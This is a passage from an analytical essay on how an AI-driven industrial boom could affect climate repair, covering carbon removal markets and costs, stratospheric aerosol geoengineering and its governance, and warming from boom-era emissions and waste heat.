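In April 2026 Microsoft employees told at least three developers that the company was shelving contracts under negotiation (Bloomberg, *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market*, 2026). By mid-July Microsoft had bought 8.55 million tonnes of credits that year, about 80% less than in the same period of 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures in ESG Post's *Microsoft reduces carbon removal credit purchases by 80%*. An 80% fall implies that Microsoft bought about 43 million tonnes in the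 first half of 2025. Johnstone and colleagues record that much for all buyers and methods in the whole year, so BloombergNEF must define purchases more broadly than they do.

Microsoft spent $41 billion on AI infrastructure between April and June, according to Loupia (2026), in *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante*. At the average 2025 price of $593 a tonne for direct air capture, that would have paid to remove 69 million tonnes of CO2, if suppliers could have provided that much. Meta is reconsidering its 2030 climate goal as AI increases its emissions, according to Barrett (2026), in *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar*.

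Rink (2026) reports in *Durable CDR Market Update* that purchases by buyers other than Microsoft and the buyers' group Frontier rose by an average of 151% a year from 2021 to 2025. These smaller buyers signed for only 17% of contracted tonnes but received 90% of those delivered, so deliveries depend less on Microsoft than contracts do. In June 2026 Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledged nearly $1 billion for future credits, according to Hale (2026) in *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*. At $200 a tonne, that would pay for about five million tonnes, roughly what the world emits in an hour.

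Public money has been unreliable too. The US government awarded up to $1.2 billion for two direct air capture hubs, one in South Texas and one in Louisiana, then considered cancelling both awards in 2025. In April 2026 the Energy Department confirmed that both hubs would keep their funding, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *US DOE restores funding for carbon capture hubs in Texas, Louisiana*. But a grant to build a plant does not cover decades of operating costs. E&E News' *Carbon removal hubs languish as DOE audits drag on* reported that Occidental, the Texas hub's developer, had not committed to building it when it last briefed investors on the project in August 2025.

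Demand required by law would be more reliable. In New Zealand's carbon market, companies can already meet their obligations with carbon removed by forests. Britain plans to admit novel removal methods to its market in 2029, and the EU is considering something similar. Rink doubts that policy will replace Microsoft's purchases in the next few years.

### Why buyers prefer emission cuts

Lapointe (2026), in *What Will It Actually Take to Scale Carbon Dioxide Removal?*, asked researchers what holds the industry back. Howard Herzog, an engineer at MIT, said the biggest barrier was finance. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect as not emitting one, but a government or company can usually avoid emissions for less. In the earlier example of an old coal plant, $26 a tonne was enough to make clean power competitive. At that price, the $200 it might cost to remove one tonne could avoid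 almost eight.

Herzog expects carbon removal to compete with emissions cuts once the world has cut emissions by 70 to 80%, because the remaining cuts would be expensive. Cutting today's emissions by that much would leave 9 to 13 Gt a year. If robots built clean energy quickly, removal could start to compete much sooner, but someone would still have to require net zero or pay for it.

*Consensus on Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Howard and Sylvan, 2024) supports his emphasis on money. Its survey of people who had published on removal drew 699 full or partial responses. Respondents rated market costs the biggest barrier and insufficient demand the second biggest. Of nine policies, they thought carbon pricing or government purchases most likely to help. Faster permitting came last, though most respondents still thought it would help.

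The survey respondents' median forecast for all removal was 2.3 Gt a year in 2050 and 10 Gt in 2100. The survey closed in December 2023, before Microsoft's slowdown and the American policy reversals, and it did not ask about advanced AI. Only 13% of the people invited took part. Most were engineers or natural scientists, so the survey is better evidence about costs than about politics. Nearly half thought the world would cut emissions significantly more if large-scale removal proved impossible. If they are right, expecting AI to make removal cheap could delay emission cuts.

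### The cost of ten gigatonnes

At $200 a tonne, removing 10 Gt a year would cost $2 trillion, or 1.7% of the world's annual output of roughly $120 trillion. If output rose tenfold and the price stayed the same, the share would fall to 0.17%. The $200 price is far below what direct air capture costs today but above the average of $163 that Howard and Sylvan's respondents expected in 2075.

The world could afford this even today. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024. But the 220 Gt of net removal needed to cool by 0.1°C would take 22 years and cost $44 trillion. Cooling by 0.3°C would cost $132 trillion, slightly more than the world now produces in a year.

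Great wealth could also let one country pay for everyone. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the $2 trillion would take 6.7% of its income today but 0.67% if that income grew tenfold. This is the strongest answer to the public-good problem, because almost 200 governments wouldn't have to agree on how to share the bill.

A country that can afford something may still not pay for it. In 1970 the United Nations asked rich countries to give almost the same share of their income, 0.7%, in foreign aid. They have become much richer since, but they gave an average of 0.33% in 2024, about the same as in 1970.

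### Whether competition would pay for removal

Binder expects competition to defeat any attempt to keep the robots out. If one American state banned them, factories would move to another, and if the United States held back, China could build a far larger industrial base. This is a good argument about factories, because the country that allows them gets most of the profit.

Building where permits are easier to get works less well for a power line or pipeline, because a permissive neighbour can't approve the stretch that crosses a reluctant county. It also gives nobody a reason to pay for carbon removal, since a country that doesn't pay gets the same cooling.

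Let D be the damage that a tonne of CO2 does to the whole world, in dollars, and s the share of it that falls on one country. Paying for removal alone is worthwhile for that country only if

s × D > cost per tonne.

In 2023 the EPA estimated D at $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020, though the US government has since stopped using the figure. The table rounds this estimate to $200 and assumes that a country with a quarter of world output suffers a quarter of the damage.

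| Case | Damage avoided worldwide | Damage avoided in the country | Cost | Net gain from paying alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's output | $200 | $50 | $200 | −$150 |
| Removal costs $40 | $200 | $50 | $40 | $10 |
| Ten times today's output | $2,000 | $500 | $200 | $300 |

So a large country could have a selfish reason to remove CO2 if removal became very cheap or the country became very rich. The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals is a partial precedent. In the 1980s the American government calculated that the phase-out would be worth the cost to the United States even if no other country joined in. Solar geoengineering is so cheap that it would easily be worth the cost to one large country acting alone, but other countries might not consent to it.

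The last row of the table is optimistic. It assumes that damage grows in proportion to output, but a rich country could protect itself with sea walls and air conditioning, and heat harms robot factories less than farms. It also leaves out interest rates. If robot factories returned 40% a year, avoiding a dollar of damage ten years from now would be worth less than four cents today. Even if several large countries each stood to gain from paying alone, each would still prefer to wait for another to pay.

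Military competition would be a weaker reason to refuse to pay for removal once a country was rich. Suppose a country reinvested half its output and doubled that output every 20 months. If it diverted 0.67% of output from investment to removal, its economy after ten years would be only about 5% smaller than that of a rival that paid nothing, which a government could reasonably accept. At today's output, removal would cost 6.7%, and paying that would seem much more dangerous to a government that believed a two-year lead meant four times as many weapons.

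At that point, removal would depend mainly on who controlled the machines and what those people wanted. Binder warns that automation could make governments less accountable. Governments now need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. If machines supplied both the revenue and the soldiers, rulers could ignore their citizens, as some rulers with large oil revenues already do. Farmers in Iowa might then be unable to stop a pipeline, but people who wanted a cooler planet would also have less power to make their government pay for it.

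## Solar geoengineering: quick cooling and slow agreement

Solar geoengineering is so much cheaper than carbon removal that raising the money would hardly delay it. The delays would come from building suitable aircraft, learning what the particles do in the real atmosphere, and agreeing on how much to cool the planet.

### How the particles would cool the planet

Stratospheric aerosol injection imitates large volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide (SO2) in the stratosphere, where it would turn into sulphuric acid over several weeks. The acid and water vapour would form droplets less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, which would scatter some sunlight back to space.

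Near the ground, rain would wash such droplets out within days. The stratosphere is too dry for rain, and its strong winds would spread the droplets around the world and towards the poles, according to SRM360. They would stay up for about a year on average, and some for two.

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, put about 15 million tonnes of SO2 into the stratosphere. The planet cooled by about 0.5°C over the following year, then warmed again as the resulting droplets fell out. This is strong evidence that the method would work, but the eruption was a single pulse, whereas aircraft would have to renew the layer every year for decades.

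Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, use assumptions that amount to

cooling in °C = S × 0.25 × 0.8,

where S is the sulphur released each year in millions of tonnes (Mt). Each Mt cuts the energy reaching the planet by 0.25 watts per square metre, and each watt per square metre cools it by 0.8°C. Cooling by 1°C therefore takes 5 Mt of sulphur a year, which makes 10 Mt of SO2. Industry already emits about 80 Mt of SO2 a year, but into the lower air.

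Smith and Wagner estimate a cost of about $1,400 per tonne of SO2. At that rate, 1°C of cooling would cost $14 billion a year, though this is an extrapolation because they planned for only 0.3°C. Monitoring the effects might add $3 billion. At $200 a tonne, removing enough CO2 to cool by 0.1°C would cost $44 trillion, enough to pay for the same cooling with particles for about 30,000 years.

The amount of SO2 needed is uncertain. Studies that Smith and Wagner cite put the effect of one Mt of sulphur at 0.15 to over 2 watts per square metre, so 1°C of cooling could take from 1 to 17 Mt of SO2 a year. In a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Segall and Margetts, of the advocacy group Climate Hub, use figures three to eight times as favourable as Smith and Wagner's, but still expect a cost in the low tens of billions of dollars per degree. Recent simulations fit the 10 Mt estimate better.

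### Lifting the sulphur to 20 kilometres

In the tropics the stratosphere begins 16 to 17 km up, and aircraft would need to reach about 20 km for the droplets to last and spread well. Airliners rarely fly above 13 km. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²AC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, A the wing area, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Air at 20 km is only about 28% as dense as at 12 km. At the same speed and wing angle, an aircraft would need wings three and a half times as large to carry the same weight. The engines also get less oxygen.

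An earlier study suggested modifying business jets, but the manufacturers told Smith and Wagner that these jets can't fly above about 16 km. Fighter jets can climb to 18 km but can't stay there. Other ways of reaching 20 km cost far more than a new aircraft would.

| Way of reaching about 20 km | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|
| New high-altitude tanker | $1,400 |
| Modernised naval gun | $19,000 |
| Balloons | about $40,000 |
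| NASA's ER-2 research aircraft | $50,000 |
| Falcon Heavy rocket, with 95% taken off its price for the lower altitude | $71,000 |

The tanker that Smith and Wagner propose would weigh as much as a medium-sized airliner but have about twice the wing area and four engines instead of two. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulphur and burn it on board, which halves the load because the oxygen comes from the air. Their plan starts with eight aircraft and 4,000 flights a year. Scaled up, their figures imply that 1°C of cooling would take about 320 aircraft and 200,000 flights a year, less than 1% of the flights airlines now make.

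The conclusion would hold even if the cost were higher. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009), an early expert study, put the cost of lifting 1 Mt a year at about $8 billion, almost three times as much per tonne as the estimate above. At that price, 1°C of cooling would cost $40 billion a year, still far less than the United States spends on its armed forces.

Two aircraft developers told Smith and Wagner that designing and certifying the tanker would take five years at best and more likely seven. A military-style crash programme could save several of those years. Smith (2024) estimates that reaching the target cooling would take about two decades from a funded decision, because deployment would also require building hundreds of aircraft and setting up bases.

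AI and robots could shorten this greatly. Manufacturers already deliver more than 1,000 airliners a year, so 320 aircraft is a modest number once a factory exists. AI could finish the design in weeks, although engineers would still have to build and fly prototypes. Lockheed flew the first U-2 spy plane, which could cruise above 20 km, about eight months after getting the go-ahead in 1954. The U-2 had to carry a camera, not 25 tonnes of sulphur, but its development shows how quickly a determined government can move. With advanced AI, a working fleet within three to five years seems plausible.

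### Existing jets at high latitudes

The stratosphere begins lower towards the poles, so existing jets could reach it there. *Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft* (Duffey, Henry and colleagues, 2025) concludes that large jets could release aerosol there, but with much weaker cooling per tonne. The droplets start closer to the bottom of the stratosphere, in sinking air, so they last only two to three months, compared with more than eight when aircraft release them at 20 km nearer the equator.

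In *The global climate response to High-Latitude Low-Altitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection (HiLLA-SAI)*, Duffey, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in three climate models. They simulated releasing 12 Mt of SO2 a year at 60° north and south, during each hemisphere's spring and early summer. The last row of the table uses their comparison with earlier simulations from two of those models.

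| Where aircraft release the SO2 | Cooling from 12 Mt a year | SO2 needed for 1°C |
|---|---|---|
| 13 km, at 60° north and south | 0.58–0.70°C | 17–21 Mt a year |
| 15 km, at 60° north and south | 0.92–1.04°C | 12–13 Mt a year |
| 21 km, at 15° and 30° north and south | about 1.3–1.5°C | 8–9 Mt a year |

In the simulations with release at 13 km, the Arctic cooled 2.4 to 3.8 times as much as the global average. That would help sea ice, but the tropics, where many of the people most exposed to heat live, would benefit less. A country could start this way while it waited for better aircraft. The jets would still need tanks and spraying equipment, and 15 km is about as high as large jets can fly.

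The simulated cooling took about ten years to level off, mainly because the ocean cools slowly, but much of the cooling came sooner. If advanced AI and a crash programme produced a full fleet in four years, most of a 1°C cooling could arrive within about ten years of the decision, much sooner than with any of the removal methods.

Marine cloud brightening would use ships instead of aircraft. The ships would spray fine droplets of seawater into low clouds to make them whiter. Australian researchers have tried it near the Great Barrier Reef, where they hope to protect coral from heat. Segall and Margetts think that brightening clouds over 5% of the ocean could cool the planet by a degree. This estimate is much less certain than the one for the stratosphere, because added particles can also make clouds thin or rain out, and clouds are among the hardest parts of the climate to model.

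### What AI could predict and what people would have to observe

*SAI 101* (Smith, 2023) lists three known side effects of sulphate droplets: heating of the stratosphere, acid rain and slower recovery of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. It also lists "unknown unknowns". AI could search for a particle with fewer of these effects, as it could for a better sorbent.

The start-up Stardust is already trying to develop one. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026) describes its attempt to make particles that stay up for about a year and reduce heating by 0.25 watts per square metre for each Mt released annually. Smith and Wagner assume the same reduction for each Mt of sulphur carried, so the new particles wouldn't reduce the number of flights, though they might do less harm.

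Solid particles also have to leave the aircraft at the right size. *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* finds that this is difficult at large scale. The particles may clump, which would change how they reflect light. The range of low-risk options may therefore be narrower than earlier modelling suggests. AI could design better nozzles, but engineers would still have to test them in thin, cold air behind a moving aircraft.

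Even familiar sulphate could behave differently than it did after Pinatubo. When aircraft keep adding SO2 to an existing layer, some of the new acid condenses on old droplets instead of forming new ones. Larger droplets reflect less light per tonne and fall faster, so each extra tonne cools less. Models include this process but give different estimates of its strength. A test with a few kilograms can't resolve the difference, because the droplets in a small plume soon spread too far apart to interact.

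AI can make climate models run thousands of times faster, which would help planners compare strategies. But an AI system trained on existing models would reproduce their mistakes. In Duffey and colleagues' simulations, the three models gave ratios of Arctic to global cooling of 3.8, 2.7 and 2.4 for the same release of SO2, and faster computing alone wouldn't reveal which was right.

Changes in rainfall would take longest to confirm. Suppose a region's annual rainfall usually varies by 20% around its average, and the particles reduce the average by 5%. To be reasonably sure that the change is real, scientists need about

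n = (2 × 20 / 5)² = 64

years of data, if they already know the old average well. Suppose AI could explain three-quarters of the natural variation (measured as variance) from ocean temperatures and other records. The unexplained part would fall from 20% to 10% and the wait from 64 years to 16. A larger release would show its effects sooner, but more people would have to live with them.

A cautious government would therefore increase the release slowly and watch the effects, which would give up some of the method's speed. It would also need better instruments. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) argues that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools that any decision would require. Its co-author Amyad Spector is a founder of Stardust, so the company has an interest in that conclusion. The general point is still sound, because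 satellites could track a distinctive particle more easily than sulphate, which also comes from volcanoes.

### Experiments, bans and talks

So far, opposition has stopped even very small experiments. A Harvard project called SCoPEx planned to study how particles behaved after releasing up to about two kilograms of them from a balloon, which is less than the amount of sulphur an airliner emits on a long flight. In 2021 the team called off its first flight, which would only have tested equipment over northern Sweden, after a council representing the Indigenous Sámi people objected. Harvard dropped the experiment in 2024 (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026).

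The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is running a £56.8 million programme on climate cooling. It funds a limited number of small outdoor experiments on questions that researchers can't answer with models. This is the kind of public programme that Harvard failed to start, but it aims to find out whether cooling could ever be safe and governable, not to prepare for deployment.

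By contrast, the American states of Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida ban both research and deployment, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026). In the latest legislative session, lawmakers in 29 states introduced 70 bills to restrict geoengineering or weather modification, but only one passed. Many supporters of the bans confuse geoengineering with "chemtrails", a false theory that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals, so better climate models would do little to change their minds.

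In October 2026, after a company surprised residents with a cloud-seeding test, Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough adopted a law requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose the plan and apply for a permit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind. The paper also notes that a test of sea-spray equipment in Alameda, California, was cancelled in 2024. Disclosure might have helped there, though it can't guarantee that a community will agree.

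Private companies have moved ahead of governments. Stardust, which three Israeli physicists founded in 2023, has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers. It says it is doing research and development and has no plans to deploy, but it has hired a Washington lobbying firm to seek regulation and possible government contracts. Make Sunsets, a much smaller American company, launches balloons carrying SO2 and sells "cooling credits". *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that the company has 13 months of cash left.

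International talks have produced little. In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention agreed to discourage geoengineering that could affect biodiversity, except in small studies. The decision is not binding, and the United States never joined the convention. In 2024 Switzerland withdrew a proposal for a UN expert group after countries failed to agree on it. At the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025, nobody submitted a draft resolution on the subject, and discussion took place in corridors and at side events (Hassan and Thompson, *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, 2025). The next assembly is in December 2027, according to Power Shift Africa's *UNEA7*.

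Interest in solar geoengineering is growing in private. More than 250 people attended a three-day meeting on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October 2026, but they remained divided over money, governance and deployment (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). Hiar (2026), in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, reports that two former officials said in September that American and European policymakers are considering the technology but won't yet say so publicly.

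### Who could act without agreement

Economists call solar geoengineering a "free driver" problem because the country that wants the most cooling can pay for it alone and so set the temperature for everyone else. International cooperation would then have to restrain countries from acting, rather than persuade them to contribute, as carbon removal requires.

Smith and Wagner counted about 50 countries with military budgets above $3 billion and thought that dozens could afford a programme. But a programme takes more than money. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) considers one that cools the planet by 1°C by mid-century. It finds that only ten states could build and run the hundred or more special aircraft needed, and that only the United States and China could keep going against strong opposition from other countries.

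Nobody could carry out solar geoengineering secretly. Even the first year would involve about 4,000 flights by aircraft the size of airliners, and the best plan needs bases both north and south of the equator. A country that flew everything from one island would need many more flights, which would be easier to notice. Opponents could impose sanctions or attack the bases.

According to Hiar, Portia Adade Williams, a researcher at a Ghanaian state institute, told a workshop in Washington that if President Trump wanted to reflect sunlight, deployment could begin within a week. A president could decide that fast, but the special aircraft don't exist and existing jets would need new equipment. That delay gives other governments time to respond, and Duffey notes in *SAI* that some people find it reassuring.

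Advanced AI would shorten this delay. If AI can design a high-altitude tanker in weeks and robots can build a fleet in a year or two, more than ten states could have such a fleet, and their neighbours would get less warning. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) describes states and companies already pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage while governance lags behind. Faster engineering could therefore bring cooling sooner but make an agreed programme less likely.

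### If the flights stopped

The particles hide warming without removing its cause. If aircraft stopped renewing them, the hidden warming would return much faster than it built up, an effect called termination shock.

Suppose greenhouse gases have caused enough warming to reach 2.5°C, and particles hold the temperature at 1.5°C. Then a war grounds the fleet. Once the particles have fallen out, the warming that has returned after t years is roughly

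W = C × (1 − e^(−t/4)),

where C is the cooling that the particles had provided. The four years is a round number for how quickly the surface and upper ocean warm, and it fits the ten years or so that the cooling took to level off in Duffey and colleagues' simulations.

| Cooling that ends | Warming back after 5 years | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2°C | 0.14°C | 0.03°C a year |
| 0.5°C | 0.36°C | 0.07°C a year |
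| 1°C | 0.71°C | 0.14°C a year |

The planet has recently been warming by about 0.027°C a year. Ending solar geoengineering that provided 1°C of cooling would cause warming about five times as fast, in addition to any warming from new emissions. Farmers and ecosystems would have only years to adjust to warming that would otherwise have taken decades. Ending 0.2°C of cooling would roughly double the current rate for a few years, which would be harmful but not catastrophic.

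In 2020 new rules forced ships to cut the sulphur in their fuel. The pollution had been brightening clouds over shipping routes, so cleaner air allowed some extra warming. Segall and Margetts call this a mini termination shock. Estimates of the warming range from a few hundredths of a degree to more than a tenth, so the episode is better evidence for the mechanism than for how bad a large shock would be.

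A short interruption wouldn't cause a shock. If each particle lasts a year on average, only about a fifth of the layer would be gone after three months. Spare aircraft and bases in several countries would make a longer stop unlikely, and cheap robots would make those spares affordable. Any other country able to restart the flights would also have a strong reason to do so. John Halstead, a researcher whose report on climate risk influenced many effective altruists, concluded that people overstate the danger of a sudden stop.

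This argument is persuasive for accidents, strikes or a change of government in one country. It is weaker for a world war or a pandemic that stopped industry everywhere, because the shock would hit people already in serious trouble. Keeping the cooling small would limit the harm in every case.

Ending the programme safely would mean reducing the particles slowly while CO2 removal replaced their cooling. Phasing out 1°C of cooling over 50 years would warm the planet by only 0.02°C a year, but without CO2 removal it would still end up 1°C warmer. Preventing that warming would take about 2,200 Gt of net removal, or 44 Gt a year for 50 years, which is as much as the world now emits each year. A programme that starts as a temporary measure could easily outlast the governments that began it, because at 10 Gt a year the removal would take 220 years, or 66 years for 0.3°C of cooling.

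### The dispute over research and use

Stardust argues that humanity may need an emergency brake if emission cuts fail. The case for this is mostly speed. If an ice sheet were close to collapse, particles could probably cool the planet within a few years, which no quantity of solar panels or capture plants could do. But cooling might not save an ice sheet that had already begun to collapse, so waiting for an emergency could mean starting too late.

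Opponents reply that nobody could govern solar geoengineering fairly. Hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which rejects the technology as a policy option and calls for an end to public funding for developing it. In a statement on Stardust's financing, which Young quotes, Mary Church of the Center for International Environmental Law said that use would create "winners and losers" and raise the question of who controls the global thermostat. Opponents also fear that the prospect of cheap cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that research would build up companies and agencies with an interest in using what they develop.

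Segall and Margetts want research and rules but don't advocate deployment. They accept that governance is hard, but argue that refusing to study a feasible technology won't prevent a desperate government from using it without tests or an agreed plan. They point to nuclear weapons, which people have managed to control, however imperfectly. Both sides can use this comparison, because the controls haven't stopped nine countries from building the weapons. Surveys on whether geoengineering weakens support for emission cuts have given mixed results, so neither side can rely on them.

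They also address the idea of waiting for artificial general intelligence to solve the problem. They argue that the tools that could cool the planet are already known, so research done now will still be useful whether or not AI speeds it up later. This argument seems right for slow observations such as stratospheric measurements, which even very good AI would need as data. It is less convincing for aircraft design, which AI might soon do far more cheaply.

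The research-only position also has a weakness. Small experiments can show how particles form and clump, but not how a full programme would change rainfall in India or Brazil. Eventually the only experiment left would be a small deployment, and governments would have to agree on who may start it and who may stop it.

### Better forecasts and the target temperature

Countries might disagree about cooling because they expect different results from the same programme, or because they expect the same results but want different temperatures. Better forecasts would help with the first kind of disagreement. A government that feared particles would ruin the monsoon might drop its objection if models with a good record showed that they wouldn't.

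Forecasts could make the second kind worse. Suppose a programme would bring nine countries a gain of $20 billion each and cost a tenth country $50 billion, and nobody knows which country would lose. Each then expects an average gain of

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = $13 billion,

and all ten might agree to it. If AI then identified the loser, that country would object. But the nine winners gain $180 billion between them, so they could pay the tenth its $50 billion and still have $130 billion left. A good forecast could destroy the original agreement and make a fairer one possible, provided the winners were willing to pay.

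Reliable forecasts would also help after the programme began. People would blame the particles for any drought or flood, and a country that felt attacked might threaten the fleet. AI could estimate how much more likely the particles had made the disaster, evidence that an international compensation fund would need. The country hit by the disaster would have to trust the model, and it probably wouldn't trust one owned by the country flying the aircraft.

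AI could also adjust the releases to suit more countries. The earlier simulations of high-altitude release used a control algorithm that varied the SO2 at four latitudes to manage the global average temperature and its pattern from north to south. But winds spread the particles around each latitude, so four release points give at most four controls for almost 200 countries. India and Egypt, for example, lie at some of the same latitudes and can't have separate settings. Countries might also disagree about which temperature to choose, and forecasts can't settle that. Russia might prefer a warmer Arctic for shipping, while a low-lying island state might want as much cooling as possible.

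## Emissions and waste heat from rapid growth

The industrial growth that could make climate repair affordable could also warm the planet. In the first decade, the main danger is CO2 from the fossil fuels that power this growth. If energy use doubled about six times, waste heat from the machines would warm the planet as much as the greenhouse gases humans have added to the atmosphere so far, even if nuclear reactors supplied all the power.

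### Fossil fuel use during the boom

An automated economy would grow faster by burning fossil fuels than by relying on solar power. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, from Binder's technical series, compares two versions of an economy whose factories run at full capacity. The economy could double in about seven months with today's energy sources, but would need 17 months on solar electricity. After two years, the fossil version would be almost four times as large as the solar one. It grows faster because today's power stations take about a month to generate the electricity needed to replace themselves, while solar farms take 1.6 years.

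Suppose clean sources supply a fifth of the world's energy at the start and double every two years, while output and energy use double every year. If today's energy use is 1, fossil energy use after t years is

F = 2^t − 0.2 × 2^(t/2).

After three years, energy use is eight times today's, but clean energy has less than tripled, so its share has fallen from 20% to 7%. On these assumptions, emissions keep rising until energy demand stops growing, and end when clean energy meets all demand. The table shows how warming depends on that timing, using 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 Gt of CO2.

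| Years of yearly doubling before demand levels off | Peak fossil emissions | Clean energy catches up after | CO2 emitted by then | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 Gt a year | 4.6 years | 110 Gt | 0.05°C |
| 1 | 82 Gt a year | 6.6 years | 360 Gt | 0.16°C |
| 2 | 170 Gt a year | 8.6 years | 950 Gt | 0.43°C |
| 3 | 350 Gt a year | 10.6 years | 2,300 Gt | 1.0°C |

Three years of yearly doubling would lead to over 80% as much CO2 as people have emitted since industrialisation.

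A real boom would probably start more slowly, because even robots would struggle to open enough mines and wells to raise fossil fuel supply ninefold in three years. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in four years and again in the next two. If all energy use grew that way and then levelled off, emissions would peak in the sixth year at about 114 Gt a year. They would total 530 Gt before clean energy caught up, enough for 0.24°C of warming. Removing that much at 10 Gt a year would take 53 years.

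Fossil fuels would not run out in time to prevent this. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) cites an estimate that burning all the remaining fossil fuels would release at least 5,000 Gt of carbon (about 18,000 Gt of CO2) and could warm the planet by 4 to 10°C.

Governments could avoid the surge by letting the economy grow only as fast as new clean energy can power it. If fossil fuel use stayed at today's level and clean energy still doubled every two years, total energy use would reach four times today's after eight years instead of six. A two-year delay seems minor compared with a tripling of emissions, but a government that feared a rival's weapons factories might refuse to wait.

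Even with clean energy, some emissions would remain. The limestone in cement kilns releases about 1.6 Gt of CO2 a year. If construction grew eightfold with today's cement, that would rise to about 13 Gt, more than the total CO2 removal in the most ambitious scenarios for 2050. Steelmaking directly emits roughly 2.6 Gt a year, mostly because blast furnaces use coal to remove oxygen from iron ore. Hydrogen or electricity can replace the coal. Making the old process more efficient would help little, since the best ironworks already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy.

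Food accounts for a quarter to a third of greenhouse gas emissions. Robots don't eat, so these emissions would grow much more slowly than factory output. They could still rise if billions of people became rich enough to eat more beef.

### Heat from the machines

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car's brakes turn its motion into heat, a lamp's light warms the walls, and a computer turns the electricity it uses into heat. The world uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year, or an average of 20 terawatts (TW). Spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, that is 0.04 watts per square metre.

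The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, a figure cited in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). That is nearly 70 times the waste heat from today's energy use. Six doublings would multiply energy use by 64, so waste heat would match the heat these gases trap today after about six years if energy use doubled every year, or 12 if it doubled every two years.

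The planet gets rid of heat by radiating it to space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. It absorbs about 238 watts per square metre from the sun, so waste heat of Q watts per square metre raises the average surface temperature from 288 kelvin (15°C) to

T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4).

This formula leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. The table also gives the warming with feedbacks included, at the rate of 0.8°C per watt per square metre used earlier for solar geoengineering.

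| Doublings of energy use | Energy use | Waste heat per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 20 TW | 0.04 W | 0.01°C | 0.03°C |
| 3 | 160 TW | 0.3 W | 0.1°C | 0.25°C |
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 2.5 W | 0.8°C | 2°C |
| 8 | 5,120 TW | 10 W | 3°C | 8°C |

The full warming would take decades to arrive because the ocean heats slowly. Unlike CO2, waste heat doesn't build up in the air for centuries, and the machines would stop adding it as soon as they were turned off.

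Climate repair would produce little waste heat. Capturing 10 Gt of CO2 a year with today's direct air capture designs would take about 2.3 TW, and the heat from that would warm the planet by about 0.004°C. Waste heat would become a problem if the economy kept growing long after it was able to repair the climate.

### How soon growth could become lethal

Balbi and Lingam estimate how long a planet like Earth could stay habitable if its inhabitants' energy use kept growing. They consider warming of about 6°C, which might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, and of about 42°C, at which the planet could begin to lose its oceans to space. They find that if energy use grew by 1% a year, the planet would become uninhabitable within 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth.

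How soon waste heat reaches a given level depends much more on how fast energy use grows than on the share of energy that becomes heat. Cutting that share by a factor of ten would delay this by about 230 years if energy use grew 1% a year, but by only a little over three years if it doubled every year.

Naudé applies similar physics to superintelligence and concludes that growth could boil the oceans about 26 to 30 years after superintelligence is invented. The calculation assumes that output grows by 35% a year, that energy use grows nearly as fast, and that all the energy adds new heat. Energy use starts at 18 TW, and the average surface temperature would reach 100°C when energy use reached about 220,000 TW.

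The 26-year figure comes from an arithmetic error. Naudé multiplies 35% by 0.9, the assumed correlation between economic growth and energy growth, but divides by 35% instead of 31.5%. The correct division gives 30 years. The 0.9 is also doubtful, because a correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, not how much one grows when the other does. But people would be in serious trouble long before the oceans boiled, because under the same assumptions the temperature would rise by 6°C in about 20 years, even without feedbacks.

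Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, estimate that Earth's surface will reach 100°C, which they call the "Kelvin limit", in 67 years. They assume that all the world's energy use will grow by 15% a year, as data centres' power demand has recently. But by their figures, AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If only AI's power demand grew at 15% a year, it would take about 40 years to match today's total energy use, so the limit would be more than a century away.

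Their model also leaves out the natural greenhouse effect, so it starts from a planet at −18°C. Starting from 15°C would shorten their 67 years to 62. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post on their work, rightly objects that the planet would become uninhabitable well before 100°C. It adds that building the data centres also takes energy.

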